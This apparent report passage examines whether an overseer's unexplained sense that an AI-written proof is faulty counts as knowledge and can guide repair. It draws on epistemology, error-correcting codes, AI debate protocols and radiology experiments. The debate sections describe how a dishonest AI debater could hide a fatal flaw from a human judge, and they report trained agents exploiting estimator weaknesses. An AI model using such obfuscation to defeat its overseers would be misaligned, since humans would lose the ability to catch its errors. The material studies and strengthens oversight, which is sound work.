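In the experiment with 1,626 people, reading about the professor lowered agreement by 0.14 points, which barely passed a one-sided statistical test, and reading about Dave did not raise it. The experiment with 555 people used Lehrer's tempucomp story almost word for word and found no significant effect either. In the experiment with 740 people, however, reading about Dave raised the share who said that Charles knows from 39% to 57%, as the researchers had predicted from Wright's results. Another group first read about a woman who sees the only real barn in an area full of fakes, and 52% said that Charles knows. Wright had found only 26% after the same story.

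The researchers tentatively favor treating the shifts in the 740-person experiment as false positives. They allow that the 555-person experiment may have missed a real effect, or that the effect may appear only with a particular story and answer format. The last possibility deserves more weight than they give it, because the jump after Dave's story was large and close to Wright's original figure, and they had predicted it. But an effect that appears only when a rock replaces the surgeon and people must answer yes or no is poor evidence that opinions about Truetemp are unstable in general.

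"Surely not" also looks overconfident given the surveys. Average agreement in the largest experiment was about 3.5, between neutral and "agree", and answers varied widely. With yes-or-no answers, 39% of those who read only the rock story said that Charles knows, compared with 61% of those who read only the tempucomp story. These percentages come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is larger than any effect of order in the 2023 results. The gap may be partly or wholly because Lehrer states outright in his version that the device is a reliable way to form beliefs.

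Results like these show how people use the word "know", and whether a philosopher is entitled to introduce a judgment with "surely". They could help predict how the public would react to an overseer who testified, "I knew it was wrong, but I can't tell you why." They cannot show whether Charles has knowledge, since most people could be mistaken, and Goldman's theory explains how. They also don't directly test BonJour's charge that Charles is irresponsible to believe what he does, because the surveys asked whether he knows the temperature. Somebody might well say that he knows it and still want a thermometer in the vaccine store. *Externalism and Conditional Reasons* notes that BonJour and Sosa set knowledge aside in their 2003 debate and argued about having reasons.

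### Four versions of the overseer's record

An overseer, unlike Norman, Amanda and Truetemp, might have a record of accuracy that the overseer or someone else could consult. Suppose 95 of the last 100 proofs an overseer flagged were faulty. Whether BonJour's charge applies depends on who knows this and on whether the record is a good guide to the proof under review.

If nobody has tested the overseer's intuition, the overseer is in Norman's position. Goldman's argument that someone with a real power would have found evidence of it is weaker here, because on problems beyond human ability an overseer may rarely find out who was right. The overseer resembles Baby Norman in that respect, but an adult also knows that few people have a trustworthy feel for superhuman mathematics, just as Truetemp should know that few people can tell the temperature to the exact degree. Someone who firmly believes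 a proof is faulty because of an untested feeling is open to BonJour's charge of irresponsibility, and so is a manager who cancels a project because of that feeling. Either could responsibly say "I have a bad feeling about this one" and send the proof for a second look, which could also become the first entry in a track record.

In the next version, the manager keeps the scores and never shows them to the overseer. BonJour himself allows that an outside observer who knew about Norman's power could use him as an "epistemic instrument", like a thermometer. The scores likewise give the manager a good reason to think that the flagged proof is faulty, so the manager escapes the charge, but the overseer does not, at least if they go beyond reporting a feeling. Oddly, the manager gains reflective knowledge by listening to somebody who lacks it.

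Secrecy also has a practical drawback, because an overseer who has never seen the scores may withdraw a correct alarm as soon as a confident engineer objects. If the manager tells the overseer "your alarms are nearly always right", the overseer has a reason to trust them without seeing the scores.

An overseer who knows the record can answer BonJour. "I have no idea what is wrong with this proof, but 95 of my last 100 alarms were right" is a reason the overseer has and can give to others, and it supports about 95% confidence. But the alarms must have been scored by something that could have shown the overseer wrong, such as a proof checker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who trusts her car's fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. Each time she looks, she concludes that the tank is as full as the gauge reads, and so that the gauge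 was right again. After many such readings she decides that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank. An overseer who rereads flagged proofs and counts an alarm as correct whenever the proof still feels wrong makes the same mistake.

It is less clear that a 95% record is enough for knowledge. Hauptli reports BonJour's view that someone with a lottery ticket does not know that it will lose, however many tickets there are. But the overseer is not much like a ticket holder. If an AI system gets 95% of its proofs wrong, a clerk who stamps "faulty" on all of them without reading any is right as often as the overseer. But the clerk would have stamped a sound proof too, while the overseer would probably have passed it. Accounts that require a belief to track the truth, such as Robert Nozick's, use this sort of difference to distinguish knowledge from a belief that is merely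 likely to be true. If the proof really is faulty and its faults caused the overseer's alarm, the overseer has a good claim to know that something is wrong. Anyone who thinks that knowledge leaves no room for a 5% error rate can say instead that the overseer knows the proof is probably faulty.

The case is hardest when the overseer's record may not cover the proof at hand. Suppose 90 of the 100 alarms were about number theory and 89 were right, while 10 were about geometry and 6 were right. The next proof is in geometry. The overseer could claim the overall record of 95% or admit to the 60% record in geometry. If the proof also comes from a model released yesterday, there may be no relevant record.

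Philosophers call this the generality problem. Suppose Smith looks out on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree near the house. The belief comes from perception, from vision, and from vision in good light, which differ in reliability, and reliabilists need to say which one counts. Lyons defines the process by whatever affects how the mind handles the information, which includes the light but not the colour of Smith's socks. For an overseer, the relevant factors probably include the subject of the proof and the model that wrote it, but not the day of the week. Ten geometry proofs are too few to show how much these factors matter. Matthew Frise adds that a process can be more reliable at one time than at another, as weather forecasting has been, so even an accurate record can go out of date.

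BonJour's charge then depends on what the overseer has learned about the change. In Beddor's example, Dina sees a red sculpture, and then a museum employee tells her that it is white and lit by red lamps. She should stop being sure that it is red, even if the employee is mistaken. Similarly, an overseer who hears that the developers have replaced the model can no longer cite the old 95% without qualification, even if the alarms are as accurate as ever. The overseer can still raise an alarm, provided they add that nobody has tested them on the new model. If the developers replaced the model without telling anyone, the overseer is blameless, and whoever knew and kept quiet is irresponsible.

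Even when the track record does cover the case, it gives the overseer the same reason every time. Suppose the overseer flags one proof that divides by zero and another that uses a word in two senses. Asked why they think either proof is faulty, they cite their 95 correct alarms out of 100. That is a good reason to believe the proof is faulty, but it doesn't explain why it is faulty, and Zagzebski and Hills would expect someone who understands to be able to explain this. A perfect record over ten thousand proofs would make the overseer's knowledge that something is wrong more secure, but it would not reveal the fault in any of them.

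## What can be corrected with an alarm that gives no location: formal results and tests on AI systems

An alarm can give engineers good reason to believe a proof is faulty without identifying what they need to repair. The mathematics of error-correcting codes, which computers use to protect data from noise, shows exactly how much more it takes to correct an error than to detect one.

### Detecting and correcting a flipped bit

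Suppose a computer has to send the bits 1011. It can add a fifth bit, the parity bit, to make the number of 1s even. The message has three 1s, so the parity bit is 1 and the computer sends 10111. If noise flips one bit, the receiver counts an odd number of 1s and can tell that the message is corrupt. But a flip in any of the five places would make the count odd, so the receiver cannot tell which bit to change back. It can ask for the message again but cannot repair it. The parity bit is much like an overseer's alarm that gives no location.

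The number of errors a code can handle depends on how much its valid messages differ from one another. If any two differ in at least d places, d − 1 or fewer errors can never turn one valid message into another, so the receiver always detects them. To correct errors, the receiver replaces a corrupt message with the nearest valid one. This is sure to work for up to t errors only if d ≥ 2t + 1, because otherwise a message with t errors could be at least as close to a wrong valid message as to the right one. With a parity bit, d is 2, so the receiver can detect one error and correct none.

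A cruder code sends each bit three times. The only valid messages are 000 and 111, and d is 3. A receiver who gets 010 can correct it to 000, but if noise flipped two bits, the original was 111 and the correction is wrong. A receiver who rejected 010 would not have accepted a wrong message in either case.

Richard Hamming, who was fed up with an error-prone punched card reader at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a more economical code in 1950. It adds three parity bits to every four bits of data. Each parity bit makes the number of 1s even across a different set of places:

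| Check | Places it covers |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

If bit 5 flips, checks A and C fail and check B passes. No other single flip produces that result, so the receiver can correct the error by flipping bit 5 back. One failed check signals an error without locating it, but the checks together locate it because they cover different but overlapping parts of the message.

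Proofs are harder to repair than bits. A wrong bit has only one alternative, so anyone who finds it can fix it. An engineer who learns that step 14 of a proof is wrong still has to find a correct replacement, which may not exist.

### Rejecting and trying again

An organisation can use an alarm that gives no location to avoid many errors, by rejecting any answer that sets it off and asking the AI system to try again. If the earlier overseer, with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, checks 1,000 answers from the system that gets 10% wrong, 20 wrong answers and 855 right ones get through, so about 2.3% of the accepted answers are wrong.

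The system then retries the other 125 problems. If each new attempt has the same 10% chance of being wrong, regardless of earlier results, 2.3% of the newly accepted answers will also be wrong. The system can repeat this until every problem has an accepted answer. This removes more than three-quarters of the errors with about 14% more attempts, and nobody has to identify what was wrong with the rejected answers.

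Having the system retry flagged answers works much less well if it repeats its mistakes. Suppose the system gets the same 100 problems wrong every time and the other 900 right every time, and the overseer always reacts to the same answer in the same way. If the overseer flags 80 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones, those 80 wrong answers never get through, but the system never solves those problems either. The 45 right answers never get through.

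The result is worse if the overseer's reactions vary from one reading to the next, because each retry then gives a wrong answer another 20% chance of getting through.

| Attempts allowed | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 36 | 898 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 67 | 900 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 89 | 900 | 9.0% |

With enough attempts, the error rate returns to the original 10%. An answer that passes only after repeated attempts is more likely to be wrong. In this example, about 13 wrong answers and only 2 right ones first pass on the third attempt, so a manager would do well to refuse any answer the overseer has already rejected twice.

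Language models can repeat a faulty step when asked to rewrite it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked Google's PaLM 2 to rewrite faulty steps in its own reasoning, with more randomness than the first time. It often produced the same step again, so they allowed it up to eight attempts to produce a different one.

### What a location is worth

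That experiment was designed mainly to measure how much it helps to know where the mistake is. PaLM 2 had worked through five kinds of puzzle, and people or a program had marked the first mistake in each piece of reasoning. In one condition, the model went back to the marked step, rewrote it and continued from there. In the other, it did the same from a step chosen at random, which is roughly what someone could ask for with an alarm that gives no location.

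| Puzzle | Average number of steps | Wrong answers put right, true location | Wrong answers put right, random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 18% | 11% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 44% | 20% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 37% | 22% |
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 24% | 12% |
| Matching brackets | 24.5 | 18% | 5% |

Knowing the location helped most on the longest reasoning, where a random guess is least likely to pick the right step. But most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location.

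Rewriting also made some answers wrong that had been right despite a mistake along the way. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the shuffled-objects puzzle, a system with 50% accuracy would improve to 68.6%, while one with 99% accuracy would drop to 92.8%. These figures are rough because the sample included only 45 right answers to that puzzle, but they suggest that correcting a very accurate system can make it less accurate.

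In simulations, the gains from correction outweighed the losses on most of the puzzles once the given location of the mistake was right about 60 to 70% of the time. GPT-4, the best of the tested models at finding mistakes, was right 53% of the time.

### Finding the step by halving

An overseer who cannot point to a bad step may still be able to lead a colleague to it if the alarm also works on unfinished arguments. Suppose a 16-step argument goes wrong at step 11. The colleague shows the overseer the first 8 steps, which do not set off the alarm, and then the first 12, which do. The first 10 do not and the first 11 do, so the error must start at step 11. Each reading halves the number of possible locations, so an argument of 1,000 steps takes about ten readings. No method that relies on yes-or-no answers can guarantee finding the error in fewer, because nine answers can distinguish only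 512 possibilities.

However, the search reliably ends at the bad step only if all ten answers are right. If half of the ten excerpts contain that step, an overseer with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate would get all ten right about 25% of the time (0.8⁵ × 0.95⁵). Five such overseers could do much better if their mistakes were independent. Counting an excerpt as bad when at least two of the five raise the alarm would give a sensitivity of 99.3% and a false alarm rate of 2.3%, and the search would end at the right step about 86% of the time. But overseers who learned from the same scored cases would probably miss many of the same errors.

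Checking the argument one step at a time would give the overseer far more chances to raise a false alarm. Tyen and colleagues saw something similar in language models, which became much worse at recognising error-free reasoning when asked about each step separately.

Halving also assumes that an argument starts to feel wrong at the step where it goes wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a mistake may become visible only later. A mathematician might wrongly assume in step 3 that a number is positive, and a reader might notice nothing until the number's logarithm appears in step 40. Halving would then lead to step 40, which is still a good place to start tracing the mistake.

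Halving could also lead a colleague to repair an abandoned calculation and leave the error that ruined the answer. Language models often try an approach, get it wrong and abandon it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in AI reasoning depend on one another, reports that 79.6% of the errors had no connection to the final answer.

### When the alarm works only on the whole

A more serious obstacle arises if the overseer can judge a whole argument but not its parts, much as radiologists sometimes sense from a glimpse that a scan is abnormal but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano described such a problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing AI debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judges. Each debater can attack one part of the other's argument, then one part of the reply, and so on until the remaining dispute is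 simple enough for the judge to check.

Barnes and Christiano used people as the debaters and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard for either side to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers designed to be extremely hard to factor. A quick test proves that the number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. A dishonest debater who insists that it is prime can pick a suitable number X and claim that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without learning something about the factors. The alarm works perfectly on the whole argument but not on either half, so the honest debater can't start to locate the error by repeated halving.

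Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust it. But they could construct harder cases for all the physics questions they had been studying, including one about icebergs. In these cases, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, she has probably relied on several false claims, but she doesn't know which ones, so questioning her can't reveal them.

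The honest debater can only reply, "There is a flaw somewhere, but I don't know where." A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, and the judge has no good way to tell the two cases apart. Checking a few steps at random seldom helps. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is bad, checking 50 has a 5% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano mention that an honest debater may have good grounds that they cannot convey in the debate, such as "an intuition based on seeing many examples". An overseer's scored record could convey such grounds to the judge, but it would not help anyone find the flaw.

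### Giving probabilities instead of pointing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side can win without finding the flaw in the other side's argument. Suppose one AI system, Alice, is the prover and claims that a bridge design is safe. Another, Bob, is the estimator and is sure that the design isn't safe, but doesn't know what is wrong with it.

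1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, for example that the foundations, the steel, the cables and the wind resistance are all adequate.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. He can say that exactly one of the four is false and that it could equally well be any of them, which gives each claim a 75% chance of being true.
3. Alice picks one of the four claims and says whether Bob's 75% is too low or too high.
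4. That claim becomes the new topic. Alice breaks it down, Bob gives probabilities for its parts, and so on.
5. When the claim is simple enough, a human judges whether it is true.

Alice scores points from Bob's errors. In a one-round version, saying that 75% is too low for a claim gains her 0.25 points if the claim is true and loses her 0.75 if it is false. If she has no more idea than Bob which claim is false, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, so on average she gains nothing. If she does know, she scores most by picking the false claim and saying that 75% is too high, which shows the judge where the flaw is. Alice now has to find flaws in Bob's probabilities, whereas under the old rules Bob had to find a flaw in her argument. She will find few if his probabilities are well calibrated.

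The full game has many rounds. Bob also loses points if his probabilities for the parts don't fit the one he gave for the whole. Later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice who catches him late can make up for earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can expect a good score against any Bob, provided she can answer every question that comes up and can break her claim down in a stable way. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average score low without needing vastly more computing power than she has. The extra computing grows quickly with the number of claims per round. It includes a factor of about 4,000 for four claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to break her argument into a few pieces at a time.

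A breakdown is stable if small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose Alice claims that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 essential steps, ρ is 1,000, so the proof could still be certain to fail even if each step had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong.

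Debate is therefore least helpful for arguments that fail if any one step is wrong. If the rules set a low limit on ρ, Alice loses even when such an argument is correct. Raising the limit enough to accept the argument would also increase the number of debates needed to catch a lie, leaving little advantage over checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write mathematical claims as proofs that a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on less exact evidence.

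The results also assume that the human judges the simplest claims correctly, and they concern Alice's average score over many questions, so she could still win with some wrong answers. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, an error the July 2026 version corrects. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, which developers would not have, so they would have to hope that training produced him. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents to play prover-estimator games and found that the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information.

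### Checking parts at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since found a simpler game with stronger guarantees. Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those parts. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that part.

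Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support her, when in fact no more than half do. She has then misreported at least a sixth of all the studies, so checking one of her claimed supporting studies at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. If she had said that 50 out of 99 studies support her, a single false report could decide the majority, and Bob would need to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

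If the debate has three levels, each with ρ equal to 4, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and 192 runs have at least a 95% chance. With 99 parts at each level, checking everything would mean examining about 970,000 of the simplest claims. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes a way to do random checks with a single AI system. The system first commits to its intermediate answers in a cryptographic record that it cannot later alter, and the checker then inspects a random sample of them. This method also works best when a false conclusion would need many false steps.

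In the game that Li and colleagues propose, Bob has to know how the conclusion depends on the parts, which is much of what Grimm means by grasping an argument. He doesn't have to know which part is false, or even suspect any of them. The inarticulate overseer, by contrast, senses that the conclusion is wrong but doesn't know what it depends on.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better if it can only ask the human judge about the simplest claims. For a proof with 1,000 essential steps, a checker needs at least 800 questions to be right 90% of the time, whether or not the proof is sound. An overseer with a reliable feeling about whole proofs could beat that limit, because the feeling is not a judgment about a single step. But finding the bad step by checking steps one at a time would still take about as many questions.

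### How well AI systems locate errors

Language models have become better at finding mistakes since Tyen and colleagues tested GPT-4, but they still have difficulty identifying the exact step that is wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 237 solutions to hard physics problems. Three leading models had written the solutions in numbered steps and made the mistakes themselves. Physicists and AI systems separately marked the first false step in each faulty solution, and the lead author settled disagreements.

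The eight models averaged 64% at telling faulty solutions from sound ones, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. They identified the step containing the error in only 26% of the faulty solutions. The best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and 4% of the sound ones. Its likelihood ratio is about 19, which makes it roughly as good at this task as the imaginary overseer with a ratio of 16.

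The gap between 64% for detection and 26% for location overstates the difference in ability, because guessing one step out of ten is harder than guessing yes or no. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored about 0.27 for detection and 0.20 for location. The gap widened when the researchers also gave the models the correct final answer, with detection rising to 0.59 and location only to 0.31. The models could then tell that a solution had failed by checking its last line, but this gave them little information about where it had failed.

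The models also relied too much on the supplied answer. Yeadon and colleagues told seven of them that the wrong answer in a faulty solution was correct. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had earlier identified the exact faulty step, it now marked the solution as sound.

When the researchers instead supplied a wrong answer alongside a sound solution, the models flagged many more sound solutions, and 83% of the new flags were on a step in the middle of the reasoning that was correct according to the labels. The models had apparently inferred that there was a mistake somewhere and then picked a step. An alarm without a location would have been less misleading, because nobody would have wasted time repairing a sound step.

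People also find it easier to agree that something is wrong than to agree where. In a pilot for the same project, six annotators marked 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but 43% on the exact step. Agreement on the step rose to 64% if answers one step apart counted as the same.

### Which part of a system to repair

Many AI systems now consist of several agents that pass work to one another, and engineers need to know which agent to fix when a task fails. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 184 records of failures from 127 such systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible, or nearly half an hour per record, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same task. Its best average score was 53.5% for naming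 the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, each with a different method.

Later results are better. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the full record of 220 failures, including the instructions and messages each agent received. The models named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time, compared with 54% and 17% when they saw little more than what the agents had written. Letting a model re-run the system from a suspected step to see what changed raised its accuracy in naming the step to 33%.

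Models trained specially for this job do better still. *ASCon* (2026) reports 82% for the agent and 64% for the step, though on a different set of failures. Even when each step can be inspected, the first error is harder to find than errors in general. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test on tool-using AI agents, the strongest model judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time.

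Both Zhang's group and Chen's tried a form of halving. They asked a model which half of the record contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. This was the worst method in the study by Chen and colleagues, identifying the correct step only 13% of the time. A single wrong choice makes the search fail, and the model has to compare two halves of a record, which may be harder than sensing whether an unfinished argument is still sound. The result suggests that halving is risky when judgments are unreliable, but it doesn't show how well an overseer with a good alarm would do.

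Engineers can improve a system without correctly diagnosing every failure. When Zhang and colleagues added up each method's verdicts on one system, all three methods identified the agent that had caused the most failures, even though the methods were often wrong about individual cases.

Bare alarms could be useful in the same way. Suppose engineers suspect one component of a system that gets 10% of its answers wrong. They run the system 1,000 times, and the overseer raises about 125 alarms. They then replace the component and run the system another 1,000 times. If the error rate has fallen to 2%, the overseer will raise only about 65 alarms. Chance would hardly ever produce such a large drop, so the engineers would have good evidence about which component to repair, although the overseer had not located a single error. As with Hamming's checks, the engineers locate the fault by choosing what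 each set of alarms covers. The method would mislead them if the new component only wrote in a style that the overseer found less suspicious, so they should also run both versions on some problems whose answers they can check.

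## Laboratory experiments on detecting without explaining and on being asked for reasons

Radiologists sometimes feel that a scan is bad before they have found anything wrong with it. One of the researchers who tested this told the radio station WBUR (2016) that radiologists say, "Sometimes when the image comes up, I just know it's bad." If the feeling is accurate, some working professionals can detect a problem without diagnosing it, and psychologists can measure how well they do it. Other experiments deal with asking people for reasons, which is probably what a manager would do next with such a person.

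### Half a second with a mammogram

In 2013, Karla Evans and her colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. The radiologists rated how abnormal each case looked, then clicked on a blank outline of the breasts to mark where the abnormality was. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, report that the radiologists could tell abnormal cases from normal ones at better than chance after only a quarter of a second, but that their clicks were no better than random after half a second. People without medical training could not tell the cases apart. Cytologists, who look for diseased cells under a microscope, can also judge images of cervical cells at a glance, according to Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*.

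Researchers in this field measure discrimination with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. With a d′ of 1, someone who favours neither answer is right 69% of the time. The radiologists in 2013 had a d′ of about 0.7 after a quarter of a second and about 1 after two seconds.

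A follow-up paper, *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016), tested 49 radiologists in four experiments. Most read thousands of mammograms a year. They saw each image for half a second, and the cancers were subtle.

| What the radiologists saw | Number of radiologists | d′ | Share right, with no leaning either way |
|---|---|---|---|
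| A breast with a lesion, or a healthy one | 15 | 1.16 | 72% |
| The lesion-free breast of a woman with cancer in the other, or a healthy one | 15 | 0.59 | 62% |
| A lesion-free patch, about an eighth of a breast, from a woman with cancer, or a patch from a healthy woman | 11 | 0.33 to 0.40 | 57 to 58% |

In an experiment with both breasts on the screen, 14 radiologists still could not say where the lesion was. They clicked on the right area 21% of the time, compared with 18% expected from random clicks. Their clicks were no more accurate when they were more confident.

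Evans and colleagues also looked for the cue the radiologists were using. Dense breast tissue is a risk factor for cancer, but the radiologists' ratings barely correlated with density. The radiologists could also do the task with an image of only one breast, so they did not need to compare the two. Filtering out the images' fine detail lowered d′ to 0.26, while filtering out the coarse detail had little effect. The researchers suspect the cue is a texture that runs through the whole breast. The study is a small example of outsiders working out what experts respond to when the experts cannot say themselves.

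The signal is weak compared with that of this report's imaginary overseer. A d′ of 1.16 corresponds to flagging 72% of cancers and 28% of healthy breasts, a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. In ordinary screening, where about 0.3% of women have the disease, a flag would raise the chance of cancer to only about 0.8%. The overseer, with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, has a d′ of about 2.5. Radiologists reach that level when they can study a mammogram for as long as they like, but they can then usually point to what worries them.

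### Lucky guesses and rough locations

Carrigan, Wardle and Rich doubted that the radiologists had detected lesions without any idea of where they were. They showed 160 mammograms, half of which contained a single mass, to 12 experienced readers for a quarter of a second or one second. When readers correctly reported a mass in dense breasts, where masses are hard to see, after a quarter of a second, they clicked on it 11% of the time, compared with 4% for random clicks. Counting near misses as well raised the figure to 20%, compared with 9% for random clicks. Some clicks that Evans's method would count as failures were therefore close to the mass.

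Guessing could explain many of the remaining cases in which readers detected a mass without locating it. Suppose a reader sees 100 images with a mass and spots 40 of the masses. If the reader guesses "mass" on 30% of the other 60, as they might on healthy images, that adds 18 correct answers. The reader would then have 58 correct detections, 18 of them without a location, despite never having sensed a mass they couldn't locate. Carrigan and colleagues found no sign in the dense images that detection without location happened more often than such guessing would produce, but they had too few of these trials for a statistical test.

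The radiologists may also have known more about the location than they could report. In a later experiment, *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, chest X-rays appeared for a fifth of a second, and a nodule drew radiologists' attention to its position even though it was irrelevant to their task. It did not have this effect on people without radiological training. The researchers do not know whether the radiologists were aware of the nodule. An employer might learn something similar from an overseer's eye movements, even if the overseer could not point to any line of a proof.

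None of this explains the result with the opposite breast. Carrigan and colleagues accept that it contained no mass to locate, and they suggest that radiologists may rely on a general impression when the abnormality has no clear position. The best reading of both sets of experiments is that radiologists who glimpse a distinct lump usually have some idea where it is, while those who sense a diffuse change cannot locate it because it has no single location.

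Half a second is also an artificial limit. An overseer who can't say what is wrong with a proof after reading it for an hour is more puzzling than a radiologist who can't say what is wrong with an image after a glimpse. Raat and colleagues tested whether extra time helps by giving 16 radiologists half a second and letting 11 look for as long as they wanted. Those with unlimited time did no better. But the researchers had told them to go by their gut feeling and not to search for abnormalities, so the experiment does not show what they would have found by searching.

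### False alarms that were early

Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, showed 23 readers 200 breast images for half a second each. Forty of the images came from women who later developed cancer but whose scans showed no visible sign of it. Given one of those images and one from a woman who stayed healthy, the typical reader would rate the first as more abnormal about 56% of the time. The figure was about 81% for a breast with cancer and 64% for the opposite breast. Although 56% is only slightly above chance, 20 of the 23 readers scored above 50%.

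This is a problem for anyone who keeps a file of scored alarms. If a clinic had scored these readers against the diagnosis at the time, every alarm about the 40 women would have counted as false. An overseer of an AI system might likewise flag a design that passes its tests this year but fails five years later. The file would then understate the overseer's accuracy unless somebody later corrected it.

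A more serious problem is that the feeling is inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) had 39 readers rate the same 160 images twice, about seven weeks apart. The readers' overall accuracy was about the same both times, but they often had strong feelings about different images in the second round. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between the two rounds, the typical reader scored 0.52, and only 13 reached 0.6, a common minimum standard for research.

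A strong impression that an image was abnormal was still informative. Among the 20 images that a reader rated most abnormal, an average of 11 showed cancer and 2 were normal, from a set with 40 of each, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.5. The 20 images rated least abnormal included 5 cancers and 4 normal ones, so a low rating was not evidence that cancer was absent. Gandomkar and colleagues advise radiologists not to ignore a strong feeling that something is wrong, and to keep searching when they have none.

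Inconsistent reactions let wrong answers through on repeated attempts, and using several overseers would help. When the researchers averaged all 39 readers' ratings of each image, agreement between the two rounds rose to 0.96. But the average could still be consistently wrong about some images.

People can detect an abnormality without diagnosing it, at least when the abnormality is diffuse. But all the evidence comes from trained people looking at familiar material, and the radiologists also knew what kind of problem they were looking for. A radiologist who says "abnormal" means "possibly cancer", which is already part of a diagnosis, whereas the overseer in the pure case cannot say even what kind of mistake a proof contains. The ability to sense breast cancer does not show that anyone could acquire the same feel for superhuman mathematics.

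### Reasons that do not match causes

A manager who asks an overseer why they raised an alarm needs to know whether the answer is true. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have influenced them, nearly all said no.

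Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who explain a judgment usually rely on a theory about what would make somebody judge that way. The explanation is right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. An overseer who flags a proof because it divides by zero might therefore explain why correctly. One who reacts to the length of the paragraphs would probably cite a plausible flaw in the logic instead, and might believe that was the reason.

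Critics objected that the two psychologists had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of one of their group's experiments also found that the subjects did have some access to their reasons. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims went too far. The weaker claim, that people can sincerely give a reason that played no part in their judgment, is much harder to dispute.

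Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature, such as earrings, that the woman they had chosen did not have. The researchers call this choice blindness.

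A careful listener might not be able to spot the invented reasons. According to a digest by the British Psychological Society, they did not differ from reasons for real choices in emotion, detail or confidence. Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the two flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half.

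These experiments show that people can invent reasons, but they don't show that people usually do. They also concern matters of taste, where no answer is correct and little depends on the choice. A radiologist might well notice if someone swapped a scan they had flagged for one they had passed. Still, the experiments somewhat support Dreyfus's suspicion that experts reconstruct their reasons afterwards.

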